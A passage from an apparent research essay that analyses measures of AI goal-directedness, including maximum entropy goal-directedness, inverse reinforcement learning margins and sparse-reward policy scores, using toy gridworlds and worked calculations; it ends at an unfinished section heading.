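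### What random goals favour

The choice also affects which behaviour we should expect from a system whose goal we don't know. Imagine a system that presses a left or right button three times while watching a screen. If it presses left first, the screen goes black for good and later presses do nothing. If it presses right first, the screen shows each later press as it happens. The system's utility function is drawn at random, with every possible outcome given an independent value from the same continuous range. How often is it best to black out the screen?

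| What the utility function may depend on | Outcomes after left | Outcomes after right | Chance that left is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full record of presses and screens | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| The record of screens | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| The last screen only | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so we can find the answer by counting outcomes. If presses count, there are as many possible records with a blackout as without one, so a random goal gives the system no reason to avoid the blackout, and optimal behaviour looks random. If only the screens count, keeping the screen on is better for most goals, because more sequences of screens remain possible. The effect is weaker when only the last screen counts, because there are three possible last screens however many steps there are, while the number of possible sequences doubles with each added step.

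State-based rewards can therefore be useful even if they can explain every policy. They make some behaviour more likely than other behaviour, so an observer can predict something before seeing what the system does. But this advantage disappears as easily as before. If the screen displayed the latest press even after going black, there would again be four records on each side.

### Promises and dances

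Another objection is that the restriction excludes real goals. Someone who keeps a promise may care about having kept it, even if breaking it would leave the world in the same condition. Someone who dances usually isn't trying to get to a particular spot on the floor. In the two-cell world, "always switch" might describe a pendulum, but it might also describe a very simple dance, which a state-based reward can't represent as a goal. "Stay put" might serve a goal too. AI Impacts describes two couples in parked cars, one enjoying each other's company and the other deadlocked over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The contented couple would be just as happy in a different driveway.

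Ngo also gives the example of a writer who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to show whether the writer has succeeded, because the records may be lost or forged. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. Ngo thinks that almost all people follow rules of conduct or ideals of character to some extent, and that these concern how events unfold. An AI service designed to use limited time and resources also has a constraint that cannot be defined in terms of individual states of the world.

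The defender could add the missing feature to the state, such as whether the system has broken a promise yet. This is reasonable if there is independent reason to think the promise matters. If the only reason is that the added feature fits the system's behavior, this is the same move that made "always switch" count as a perfect agent.

A better answer is probably to claim less. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes separates preferences about future states of the world from all other preferences, and in discussing the theorem describes systems with preferences about the distant future as scary. A researcher worried about such systems can use state-based rewards to look for them and accept that dancers will score badly. A low score then means only that the system isn't steering towards a state on the list, and it may still have other goals.

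AI Impacts suggests looking at what goes on inside the system. Whether a creature is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer's ability to invent a utility function for its twitching doesn't show whether it is coherent. The deadlocked couple will presumably resolve their argument and drive off, while the contented couple will stay. Looking inside helps only if we can find something there that works like a preference, and AI Impacts admits that it isn't obvious what that would be.

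Without looking inside the system, we could still change its world and see what it does. Suppose someone swaps the effects of the two buttons in A. A dancer that wants to keep changing cells will start pressing "stay" there once it notices the swap, because "stay" now moves it. The pendulum will keep pressing "switch" and get stuck in A. A system whose goal is to press "switch" would also get stuck, and we could not distinguish it from the pendulum however we rearranged the floor.

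## Does it help to fix in advance what the goal may be about?

Fixing in advance what the goal may be about helps if the researcher leaves enough features of the world out. Before scoring anything, the researcher chooses target variables, the features that a candidate utility function may depend on. For example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese. If the only target variable is whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that seeks the cheese scores well and a mouse that always goes left scores zero. If the target variables are the cheese's position and the mouse's move, both mice get the maximum score.

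MacDermott and colleagues built maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) around the choice of which variables a goal may be about. They accept that any measure needs some way to avoid the trivial result that every policy maximises a utility function fitted to its own behaviour. MEG avoids it by letting the researcher exclude the system's actions from those variables.

### From a causal diagram to a score

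MEG starts with a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or right, each with probability 1/2. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The three variables are the cheese's position, the mouse's move and whether it gets the cheese. The position influences the move, and together they determine the outcome.

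The researcher marks the outcome as the target variable and the move as a decision variable, meaning something the mouse may be choosing to achieve a goal. Suppose for now that we know to test the utility function that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

We then need to know how a mouse with that goal would behave. It would be too strict to expect perfect behaviour, because a mouse that wants cheese can still make mistakes. So MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility the mouse could reach. For each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most unpredictable policy that does exactly that well. This adds no assumptions about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. With a single decision, these policies choose each action with probability proportional to

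exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the mouse tosses a coin, at a large β it nearly always goes for the cheese, and at a negative β it tends to avoid it.

Finally, we see how well these policies predict the real mouse. For each β, we average the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move the mouse actually made, and subtract the same figure for random guessing. The score is the result for the best β:

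MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(move | position) − log ½]

If there are several decisions, the terms add up.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best β is the one that makes the model do the same, β = log 2. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50 (with natural logarithms), compared with log ½ = −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the probability the model gives to that action approaches 1 as β grows without limit. The average log probability therefore approaches 0 and the score is 0.69, or one bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two actions.

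Searching over β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If we kept β at 1 and doubled the utilities, the average log probability for the perfect mouse would improve from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. With the search, doubling the utilities just halves the best β.

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MEG is then the highest score across all utility functions over the target variables, although one could average the scores instead. This step can bring back the trivial result that every policy counts as goal-directed.

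### Four mice

Comparing four mice under three choices of target variables shows how much depends on the list:

| Mouse | Target: cheese obtained or not | Target: move | Targets: cheese position and move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the cheese is the only target, we effectively have three utility functions to try: the mouse likes getting cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care. Each predicts the same chance of going towards the cheese whichever side it is on. The mouse that always goes left goes towards the cheese half the time, so the best prediction is a 50% chance and its score is 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because avoiding it every time is no more likely to happen by accident. MacDermott and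 colleagues mention that one could give the cheese-avoider a negative score when testing the hypothesis that it likes cheese.

When the move is the only target, a utility function can favour left or right but can't take the cheese into account. The seeker and the avoider each go left half the time, so both scores drop to 0. When position and move are both targets, the utility function can assign a separate value to each of their four combinations. It can therefore match the copying reward, so every deterministic mouse scores 0.69.

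Leaving out the move isn't enough to prevent this. If the targets are the cheese's position and whether the mouse gets it, the scores are the same as in the last column, because those two facts together show which way the mouse went.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. As the table shows, this also requires the targets to include the situation in which the system acted, unless that situation never varies. A language model's output text meets this requirement because each word the model writes becomes part of the situation for the next. The paper's example of an uninformative score is a language model's score with respect to the text it outputs.

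Fixing in advance what the goal may be about helps only if something else that affects the outcome varies. If the cheese were always on the left, no one could distinguish a mouse that always goes left from one that seeks cheese.

The same problem arises for systems that follow instructions. MacDermott and colleagues say that the targets must include the instruction, since otherwise a robot that fetches tea or coffee as requested would look indifferent to which drink it brought. But if the targets are the instruction and the drink, and the robot chooses by pressing a tea button or a coffee button, then every deterministic robot gets the maximum score, including one that always brings the wrong drink. To get a useful score, the experimenter could swap the two buttons at random and let the robot see the labels. A robot that always presses the left button would then score 0, and one that brings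 the requested drink would still score 0.69.

### The log-probability reward

The last column of the table is a case of a general result. If a utility function may depend on both state and action, MEG measures only how deterministic a policy is.

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability in every state, and define the reward

*r*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a*|*s*)

with β = 1. In an MDP with several steps, the maximum entropy policies weigh future rewards as well as immediate ones, so we work backwards from the last decision. There, the model chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*r*) = π(*a*|*s*). These numbers already add up to 1, so the model chooses exactly as π does. The value of being in a state, in this framework, is the logarithm of that sum, which is log 1 = 0. At the decision before, the future is therefore worth 0 whatever the system does. Only the immediate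 reward counts, and the same calculation applies. Repeating this back to the first step, we find that the model is identical to π everywhere.

No model can predict π better than π itself, so no other utility function can score higher. The score per decision is

log(number of actions) − entropy of π

which is zero for random action and rises to the maximum as the policy becomes deterministic. For a fully deterministic policy, the logarithm is infinite for actions the system never takes, but the copying reward with ever larger β reaches the same maximum.

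Other rewards fit too. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) characterises all the rewards that produce a given policy when the system gets a bonus for unpredictable choices, which leads to policies of the same form as MEG's. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward produces both the policy and those values. Setting all the values to 0 gives the log-probability reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy's probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so it fixes only 30 numbers and leaves 10 free.

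Cao and colleagues also work out when a reward on states alone can produce a policy exactly. The policy must satisfy a list of equations with only one unknown per state, so most policies fail. In the two-cell world, the system must move to A with the same probability from either cell. A system that goes to A 80% of the time from either cell meets this condition, but one that switches cells 80% of the time doesn't.

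MEG doesn't need an exact fit, so it can score policies that fail the exact test. With state-based rewards and a random starting cell, "go to A" and "go to B" score 0.69 per step, while "stay put" and "always switch" score 0. These scores agree with our earlier results on which policies could be uniquely optimal. A system that goes to A 80% of the time scores 0.19 per step, the same as the mouse.

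This assumes that each step has its own reward, depending on that step's state, and that the utility is the sum of these rewards. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for MDPs this way, but their general definition allows the utility to be any function of all the target variables together. If the targets are the cells at every step, the utility can then increase with each change of cell, and "always switch" again gets the top score.

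### When several policies are optimal

MEG handles the constant reward well. If every policy earns the same reward, the only maximum entropy policy is to act at random, so every policy scores 0. The less obvious empty reward, whose four values cancel out over any run, also gives 0 for this reason.

The score falls gradually as more policies become optimal for the reward. Suppose a mouse chooses among four tunnels and always enters one that has cheese in it. If only one tunnel has cheese, there is a single best policy and the score is log 4 = 1.39. If two have cheese, a mouse that wants cheese could take either, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2 and the score is log 2 = 0.69. With cheese in three tunnels the score is 0.29, and with cheese in all four the reward is constant and the score is 0. The more tunnels have cheese, the weaker the evidence that the mouse wants it, because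 the mouse is more likely to find cheese by chance.

Unlike MEG, a plain count of correct moves does not adjust for chance. When Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on grids, they counted any optimal move as correct. On an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are optimal, so a system that moves at random would be right half the time, while its MEG would be 0.

For a single fixed utility function, the score in an MDP depends on the policy only through its expected utility. The log probability of each action under the model is β times the difference between the value of the action and the value of the state. When we add these differences over a run and average, the intermediate values cancel, leaving β times the policy's expected utility plus a term that is the same for all policies. For example, if a mouse never errs when the cheese is on the left and errs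 40% of the time when it is on the right, it gets the cheese 80% of the time overall. With the cheese as the target, it scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that errs 20% of the time on each side. If the targets are position and move, the first mouse scores 0.36, because a utility function over both can fit the pattern of its mistakes.

### A walk along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 gridworld. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row in between. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it an extra square up, so walking next to the cliff is risky.

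Each policy received two scores. The known-utility score uses the environment's actual reward. The algorithm raises β if the real policy gets more reward than the model and lowers it if the policy gets less, until the two get the same reward. For the unknown-utility score, the algorithm also searches over utility functions on states, represented by a small neural network. This search can miss the best utility function, so the resulting score is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

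In the first experiment, the system made a random move with probability ε and the optimal move otherwise. The table gives some of the results:

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores drop towards zero as the policy becomes more random. The known-utility score drops surprisingly fast, given that a fully optimal policy scores 37.8. This is probably because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones in MEG's model, whereas this system is as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. The model can only fit the falls off the cliff with much more randomness than there is. The search over unknown utilities can avoid this problem by finding a utility function for which the falls matter less.

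In the second experiment, the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four squares, and scored an optimal policy for each version:

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score mostly falls as the goal grows, though it rises a little at the end. It falls because, as with the tunnels, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The unknown-utility score hardly changes. MacDermott and colleagues explain this by plotting where the system spends its time. Even with four goal squares, the optimal policy consistently heads for the nearest ones, so it does just as well on a utility function that rewards only those squares as on the environment's own reward. Fewer policies do well on this narrower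 function, so doing well on it is stronger evidence of a goal, and the unknown-utility score stays high.

That explanation is convincing, but it also means the best-fitting goal can be narrower than the real one. Any of the four squares would have met the system's goal equally well, but the search makes it look as if the goal was to reach the nearest. This is the same problem as Rajcic and Søgaard's tennis-player problem.

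In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. A complete search that included the real reward would score at least as high as the real reward, so this search must have failed to find the real reward or any equally good alternative, even in a grid of 40 squares.

Neither experiment tests whether restricting the targets to states prevents the trivial verdict, because all the policies are optimal or noisy versions of optimal ones. A test would need a regular but aimless policy, such as one that follows an arbitrary fixed instruction in every square. A measure that tracked only how deterministic a policy is would also fall to nearly zero as ε rises. If the system has four possible moves, such a measure would drop by about 25% at ε = 0.1, close to the unknown-utility score's drop of about 24%, from 34.3 to 26.1. At ε = 0.5 the gap is larger, with the determinism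 measure dropping by 77% and the unknown-utility score by 92%.

In the ten-cell world, the system can move from any cell to any cell, so with state-based rewards the model predicts the same probabilities for the next cell wherever the system is. If a system alternates between two cells forever, a reward that favours those two cells equally and no others predicts its moves fairly well. The system scores log 10 − log 2 = 1.61 per step, out of a maximum of 2.30, whereas the same behaviour scored 0 in the two-cell world.

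The pendulum is not a special case. Every deterministic policy without memory ends up repeating a loop of cells, and in a world of ten cells the loops are usually short. If we pick one of the 10¹⁰ policies at random, an average of only 3.7 of the ten cells lie on a loop. The average score over a long run is therefore at least log(10/3.7), or about 1.0 per step. This is more than 40% of the maximum, for policies that nobody designed to get anywhere. Random action still scores 0, as does a policy that visits all ten cells in turn, so a researcher would need the scores of arbitrary policies to see that 1.0 is unimpressive in this world.

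### Tomorrow and next week

A goal may lie too far in the future to measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that often makes measuring it unnecessary. The theorem applies when certain nearer variables block every path between the system's decisions and the distant outcome in a causal diagram, so that the decisions give no further information about the outcome once those variables are known. The MEG score for the nearer variables is then at least as high as the score for the distant outcome.

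To prove it, take any utility function U over the distant outcome *t*. Give each setting *s* of the nearer variables the average utility that follows from it:

U′(*s*) = Σ P(*t*|*s*) U(*t*), summed over the outcomes *t*

Because the nearer variables block every path, P(*t*|*s*) is the same for every policy. So every policy has the same expected utility under U′ as under U, and the two functions lead to the same maximum entropy policies. We can therefore use a nearer goal to make any prediction we could make from a distant one.

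MacDermott and colleagues call the nearer aims pseudo-terminal goals, because a system that wants them only as a means looks just like one that wants them for their own sake. They conclude that if a system is steering towards something next week, its behaviour tomorrow will already show signs of a goal.

The theorem's conclusion can fail when its condition about blocked paths isn't met. For example, suppose a mouse finds a key on its way to some cheese. It needs the key if the door ahead is locked, but if the door is open, the key slows it down so much that another mouse gets to the cheese first. A clever mouse picks up the key only when the door is locked. If the door is locked half the time, the mouse's goal-directedness score is 0.69 for getting the cheese and 0 for having the key. The theorem doesn't apply because the door affects both the mouse's decision and its chances of getting the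 cheese, and the key doesn't block that path.

The nearer variable can also be a complete record of what the system saw and did. Given the record, the probabilities of everything that happens later depend on the world and not on the policy, so the same construction works for any later outcome, and the record scores at least as high as any goal about the future. But a utility function over the record can contain the log-probability reward, so this score measures only how deterministic the policy is. The record has to include what the system saw because an action alone can score lower than a later outcome. In the table of mice, the seeker scores 0.69 for the cheese and 0 for the move alone, because you can't tell from the move whether the mouse succeeded without knowing where the cheese was.

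The inequality holds in one direction only. Moving the targets closer to the decision makes a researcher less likely to miss a real goal but more likely to find one that isn't there. A system that scores highly on tomorrow's variables may or may not have goals about next week, and the only way to find out with MEG is to measure next week's variables as well.

### Choosing the variables

With a short list of targets, a policy may get a misleadingly low score because it is strongly directed at something the researcher didn't think to measure. The mouse that always goes left might be seeking the warm spot at that end of the grid, but it would score 0 if the cheese were the only target. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goals.

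They also warn that the score can change with how finely the researcher describes a variable. Suppose the mouse can go to cheddar on one side or brie on the other, and always picks the cheddar. The score is 0 if the target is whether it gets any cheese, because every policy succeeds, but 0.69 if the target is which cheese it gets. More detail cannot lower the best score, because any utility function that ignores the detail is still allowed. Two researchers who use different lists therefore can't compare their scores directly, and the one with the longer list will tend to find more goals.

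Describing the decision in more detail can instead lower the mouse's score as a share of the maximum, even if the mouse behaves the same way. If we also record whether it walks or runs, there are four actions and the maximum rises to 1.39. A mouse that always runs to the cheese still scores 0.69 if walking would also get it there, so its share falls from 100% to 50%.

The score also depends on what the diagram includes as the system's observations. The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor nose. It always follows the smell, which points the right way 80% of the time. If the diagram has an arrow straight from the cheese to the move, the mouse scores 0.19. If the diagram includes the smell as what the mouse responds to, following it is the uniquely optimal policy and the score is 0.69. The second diagram seems better for measuring what the mouse is trying to do, but a researcher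 can draw it only after finding out about the nose.

MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of a grid and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and watching how the system adapts might separate real goals from ones that merely happen to fit its behaviour, but they leave that to future work. Computing MEG already requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment, and it may be infeasible in large environments.

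Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency must depend on such choices. They call these choices a "reference frame", which includes where we draw the system's boundary, which causal variables we use and what we count as meaningfully pursuing a goal. In one of their examples, a broken thermostat always sets the temperature to 20°, and one could describe it as having the goal of doing so.

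With MEG, we can at least trace the disagreement about the thermostat to the choice of target. Suppose the thermostat has only two settings, 18° and 20°, and the people in the room want each equally often. If the target is the setting, the broken thermostat gets full marks and a working one gets 0. If the target is whether people get the temperature they asked for, the scores are reversed. Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. That seems too strong when the person measuring has a particular concern. Someone who wants to know whether the thermostat serves the people in the room has a good reason to prefer the second target, though that reason comes from what they want to find out and not from the thermostat's behaviour.

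## Does preferring sparse rewards separate purposeful policies from arbitrary ones?

Preferring sparse rewards does little to separate purposeful policies from arbitrary ones unless we have already limited what the reward may depend on. A sparse reward is zero, or nearly zero, on all but a few states or transitions. Sparsity is appealing on a floor of a hundred cells because a reward for being in one particular cell accounts for a hundred moves with a single number, while the copying reward for an arbitrary policy needs a separate entry for every cell. But in the two-cell world, a single reward for moving from A to B makes "always switch" uniquely optimal.

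### A margin and a penalty

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning met this problem first, because they wanted to recover one reward and found too many. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* called it degeneracy: a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward that best separates the observed policy from the others. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also preferred small rewards, on the grounds that these are simpler. Together, the two preferences amount to maximising

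(sum of the margins in all states) − λ × (sum of the sizes of all rewards)

The margin in a state is the gap in value between the policy's action and the next best one. The search covers only rewards for which the policy is optimal, and it caps the size of each reward because otherwise scaling up all the rewards would widen the margins without limit. The researcher chooses the penalty weight λ. Penalising the sum of the rewards' sizes tends to push small rewards to zero, so a higher λ usually leaves fewer states with nonzero rewards.

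In the two-cell world with state-based rewards *a* and *b*, the margins for "go to A" add up to 2(*a* − *b*). With a cap of 1, the best reward is 1 in A and −1 in B when λ is below 2, and 0 in both cells when λ is above 2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) proves that such a cut-off always exists and suggests setting λ just below it to get the simplest reward. Here that reward isn't sparse, because it is nonzero in both cells.

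For "always switch", the only state-based rewards that qualify have *a* = *b*. The margins are then zero, and any penalty reduces the reward to zero. So the restriction to state-based rewards already excludes "always switch" before the margin or the penalty is applied.

If we allow rewards on transitions, the margins for "always switch" add up to the two rewards for switching minus the two rewards for staying. This sum is largest when the rewards are 1 for switching and −1 for staying. That is the copying reward with −1 in place of 0, so a criterion meant to remove degeneracy leads to the most degenerate reward available.

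The penalty separates these policies better. As λ rises, "always switch" and "stay put" both lose their rewards at λ = 1, while "go to A" keeps one until λ = 1 + 2γ, or 2.8 when γ = 0.9. Between these two values, its only reward is for staying in A. That reward widens the margin in both cells, because a system in B that looks ahead also has reason to head for A. The copying reward for "always switch" needs a separate reward for each cell to get the same margin in each. So a penalty on size can favour the policy that looks purposeful, at least if somebody scores policies by the λ at which they lose their last reward, which Ng and Russell did not set out to do.

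Neither preference has much justification beyond tidiness. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as ways to get a unique answer. They sort policies by whether a state-based reward can make them strictly optimal, merely optimal, or neither. The last group is empty if constant rewards are allowed, since a constant reward makes any policy optimal, but the distinction makes sense once we exclude them. They then look for the smallest reward under which the policy's action beats every alternative by a margin of at least 1. No such reward exists for "always switch", which is a clearer result than a reward of zero.

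Margins are still used. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a version in which the policy's action should beat each alternative by a fixed amount, though some shortfall is allowed. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the candidates again include the copying reward.

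The method can work well when the policy has a goal. Zhu and colleagues gave it the optimal policy for a known reward on a 16-by-16 grid, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 means the same pattern and a random reward scores about 0. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the original policy in 94% of cells.

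Their other example was a "greedy snake" that chases a reward around a 48-by-48 grid. Each time it collects the reward, another appears somewhere else. No single reward on positions fits the whole track, so the method would probably return zero for a system that is clearly pursuing a goal. Zhu and colleagues therefore cut the track into stretches and fit a separate reward to each, taking the times of the cuts as given. This is sensible for the snake, but the number of cuts also needs a limit. If every stretch were one step long, a wanderer would get a new goal at every step and reach all of them.

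### Three ways to draw a policy

A different approach is to ask how many rewards a policy is optimal for, instead of whether there is one. Xu and Rivera compare three ways of drawing a policy at random:

- Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random in each state.
- Uniform reward sampling gives every state or transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards.
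- Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but gives random rewards to only *k* of the states or transitions, and zero or nearly zero to the rest.

The score of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods. For example,

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies)

If there are *N* deterministic policies, the denominator is 1/*N*, so the score is *N* times the share of random rewards for which π is optimal. A score of 1 means that π is optimal as often as expected by chance. The average over all policies is always 1, so this measure can't give every policy a high score. The copying reward can still be drawn, but its existence is no longer enough to give π a high score.

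Xu and Rivera use sparse rewards in the numerator to keep convoluted rewards from explaining a policy. Specifying rewards for a few transitions is simpler than specifying them for all, so sparsity is a rough measure of description length. They also expect policies drawn this way to be far-sighted, since a system with few rewards may have to travel to reach one.

In a world with many states, nobody can list all the rewards for which a policy is optimal. Xu and Rivera get round this by training a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into two groups. Toss a coin, and draw a policy from random rewards if it lands heads and from random policies if it lands tails. Write *p* and *q* for the probabilities of drawing π in the two cases. By Bayes' theorem, the probability *c* that π came from the heads side is

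*c* = ½*p* / (½*p* + ½*q*) = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

So 1 − *c* = *q*/(*p* + *q*), and dividing one by the other gives

*c* / (1 − *c*) = *p* / *q* = G(π)

A classifier trained on many labelled policies from both classes can estimate *c* for a new policy. The score is the odds, *c*/(1 − *c*), so a policy with an estimated 75% chance of having come from a random reward scores 3.

### The scores in the two-cell world

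With only four policies, we can work out the scores without a classifier. Suppose each of the four transitions has a random reward and the discount rate is close to 1, so that only the long run matters. A system can then settle in A and collect the reward for staying there, settle in B and collect the reward for staying there, or alternate and collect the average of the two rewards for switching. The optimal policy does whichever gives the most reward per step.

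An average of two random numbers is less likely to be very high than a single random number, so "always switch" is optimal a little less than a third of the time. If the average is *m*, each of the other two numbers is lower with probability (1 + *m*)/2, and both are lower with probability (1 + *m*)²/4. Since *m* has mean 0 and variance 1/6, the overall probability is (1 + 1/6)/4 = 7/24. "Go to A" and "go to B" split the other 17/24 equally. "Stay put" is optimal only if the two cells are equally rewarding, which has probability zero. Multiplying these probabilities by four gives scores of 1.42 for each "go to" policy, 1.17 for "always switch" and 0 for "stay put".

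This is a respectable start, because the two policies that look purposeful score highest, but the pendulum still scores above chance. The exact scores depend on the discount. With γ = 0.9, the purposeful-looking policies score 1.36 and 1.17, and the pendulum scores 0.12.

Now make the rewards as sparse as possible, with a random reward on one transition and zero on the rest. There are eight equally likely cases:

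| The only reward is for | Optimal if it is positive | Optimal if it is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in A | Go to A | Go to B, always switch |
| Staying in B | Go to B | Go to A, always switch |
| Moving from A to B | Always switch | Go to A, stay put |
| Moving from B to A | Always switch | Go to B, stay put |

If we split ties evenly, "always switch" gets three of the eight cases, each "go to" policy gets two and "stay put" gets one. The intermediate levels of sparsity take more bookkeeping but follow the same trend:

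| Transitions with a reward | Go to A | Go to B | Always switch | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each step towards sparsity lowers the scores of the two purposeful policies and raises the score of "always switch". "Stay put" also rises above zero once only two transitions have a reward. "Always switch" gains because half of the transitions lead from one cell to the other, and if one of those is the only transition worth making, the system has to keep going back to repeat it. This happens less with dense rewards, because the trip back has its own random reward, which is usually worse. Allowing only positive rewards makes the problem worse, with "always switch" scoring 2 and each "go to" policy scoring 1.

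Xu and Rivera draw *k* at random in their small worlds, so we should average the rows. "Always switch" then scores 1.30 and each "go to" policy 1.27. Xu and Rivera also propose dividing the score for sparse rewards by the score for dense ones, to measure how sparse a policy's rewards are given that it fits some. This ratio is 0.89 for "go to A" and 1.12 for "always switch". The highest ratio goes to "stay put", the paperweight's policy. It grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1, because the policy's score for dense rewards goes to zero and its score for sparse rewards doesn't.

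With rewards on states instead of transitions, each "go to" policy scores 2 and the other two score 0. The scores are the same whether one cell has a reward or both do, because either way one cell is better than the other and the optimal policy is to go there. So restricting rewards to states is what separates the policies, and sparsity adds nothing. The restriction is also as fragile as before, because if the state includes the system's last move, "always switch" is again optimal for 7/24 of dense random rewards.

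A defender could fairly object that a world of two cells is too small for anything to be far away. In a corridor of a hundred cells, with state-based rewards and γ = 0.9, a system in a cell with reward 0.5 will leave for a cell with reward 1 only if it is at most seven steps away, assuming the cells in between have zero reward. With dense random rewards, the system therefore tends to settle in a good cell nearby, and different starting points lead to different cells. If one cell has a positive reward and all others have zero, the system heads for that cell from anywhere in the corridor. A policy that does this is much more likely under sparse rewards than dense ones, so here the ratio does distinguish policies with a single distant destination from those with several local ones. But both kinds of policy are purposeful, and restricting rewards to states had already made most aimless policies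 unlikely.

### Ten thousand small worlds

Xu and Rivera tested the score in 2024 on 10,000 randomly generated MDPs, each with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one action that left the system in the same state (a self-loop). In half of the MDPs, they assigned random rewards to a number of randomly chosen transitions and computed the optimal policy. In the other half, they used a random policy. The classifier had to distinguish the optimal policies from the random ones without seeing the rewards.

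The classifier did best with a few features chosen by hand. The most useful was whether the policy took self-loops, then how many other states could be reached from the states it visited, then how long it took to settle into a repeating loop. Policies from random rewards took fewer self-loops and visited states from which more other states could be reached. Adding more features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did hardly better than logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features.

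Xu and Rivera connect these features with power-seeking, since a system that keeps moving to well-connected states keeps its options open. The self-loops also have a simpler explanation. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, regardless of reward. An optimal policy stays only where staying yields more reward than anything within reach, which is true of few states. The two-cell world has the same pattern, where "stay put" takes two self-loops and has the lowest score. Self-loops are therefore a good sign that nobody chose the policy for its rewards, but a weaker sign that the policy is aimless, since the sentry also stays put.

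This experiment compared policies from rewards with random policies, so success in it is little evidence about sparsity. The classifiers failed the direct test, which was to tell sparse rewards from dense ones. Xu and Rivera attribute this failure to the classifiers and the features. Those may have contributed, but the sampling method probably matters more. If every number of rewarded transitions is equally likely, the sampled rewards are not sparse on average, because about half of the transitions have a reward.

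The two-cell world shows that policies for sparse rewards may differ little from policies for dense ones. On average, a random policy takes a self-loop in one of the two cells, compared with 0.71 cells for dense-reward policies and 0.72 for sparse-reward policies. Self-loops are therefore nearly useless for telling sparse from dense, although they are the most useful feature for telling either kind from random policies. Even the best possible classifier, given all the probabilities in the earlier table, could tell sparse from dense correctly only 54% of the time.

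The self-loops also mattered for the method as a whole. When Xu and Rivera drew the transition probabilities completely at random, the classifiers performed worse. They drew 10,000 random rewards and found that the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times. Making the rewards sparser did not make the distribution of optimal policies less even.

That fits a theorem of Harwood, Faustino and Altair, which *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) also states. Under the theorem, any non-constant reward is equally likely to favour each deterministic policy in a random environment, so a reward on one state is no better at picking out policies than a reward on all of them. The theorem concerns one reward in many environments, while Xu and Rivera drew many rewards, so it doesn't strictly predict what they saw. Their test was also rather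 weak. With about a million policies, even one a hundred times likelier than average would come up only about once in 10,000 draws. Still, both results suggest that the score depends on the structure of the world, such as whether an agent can stay where it is.

### The taxi that drove the wrong way

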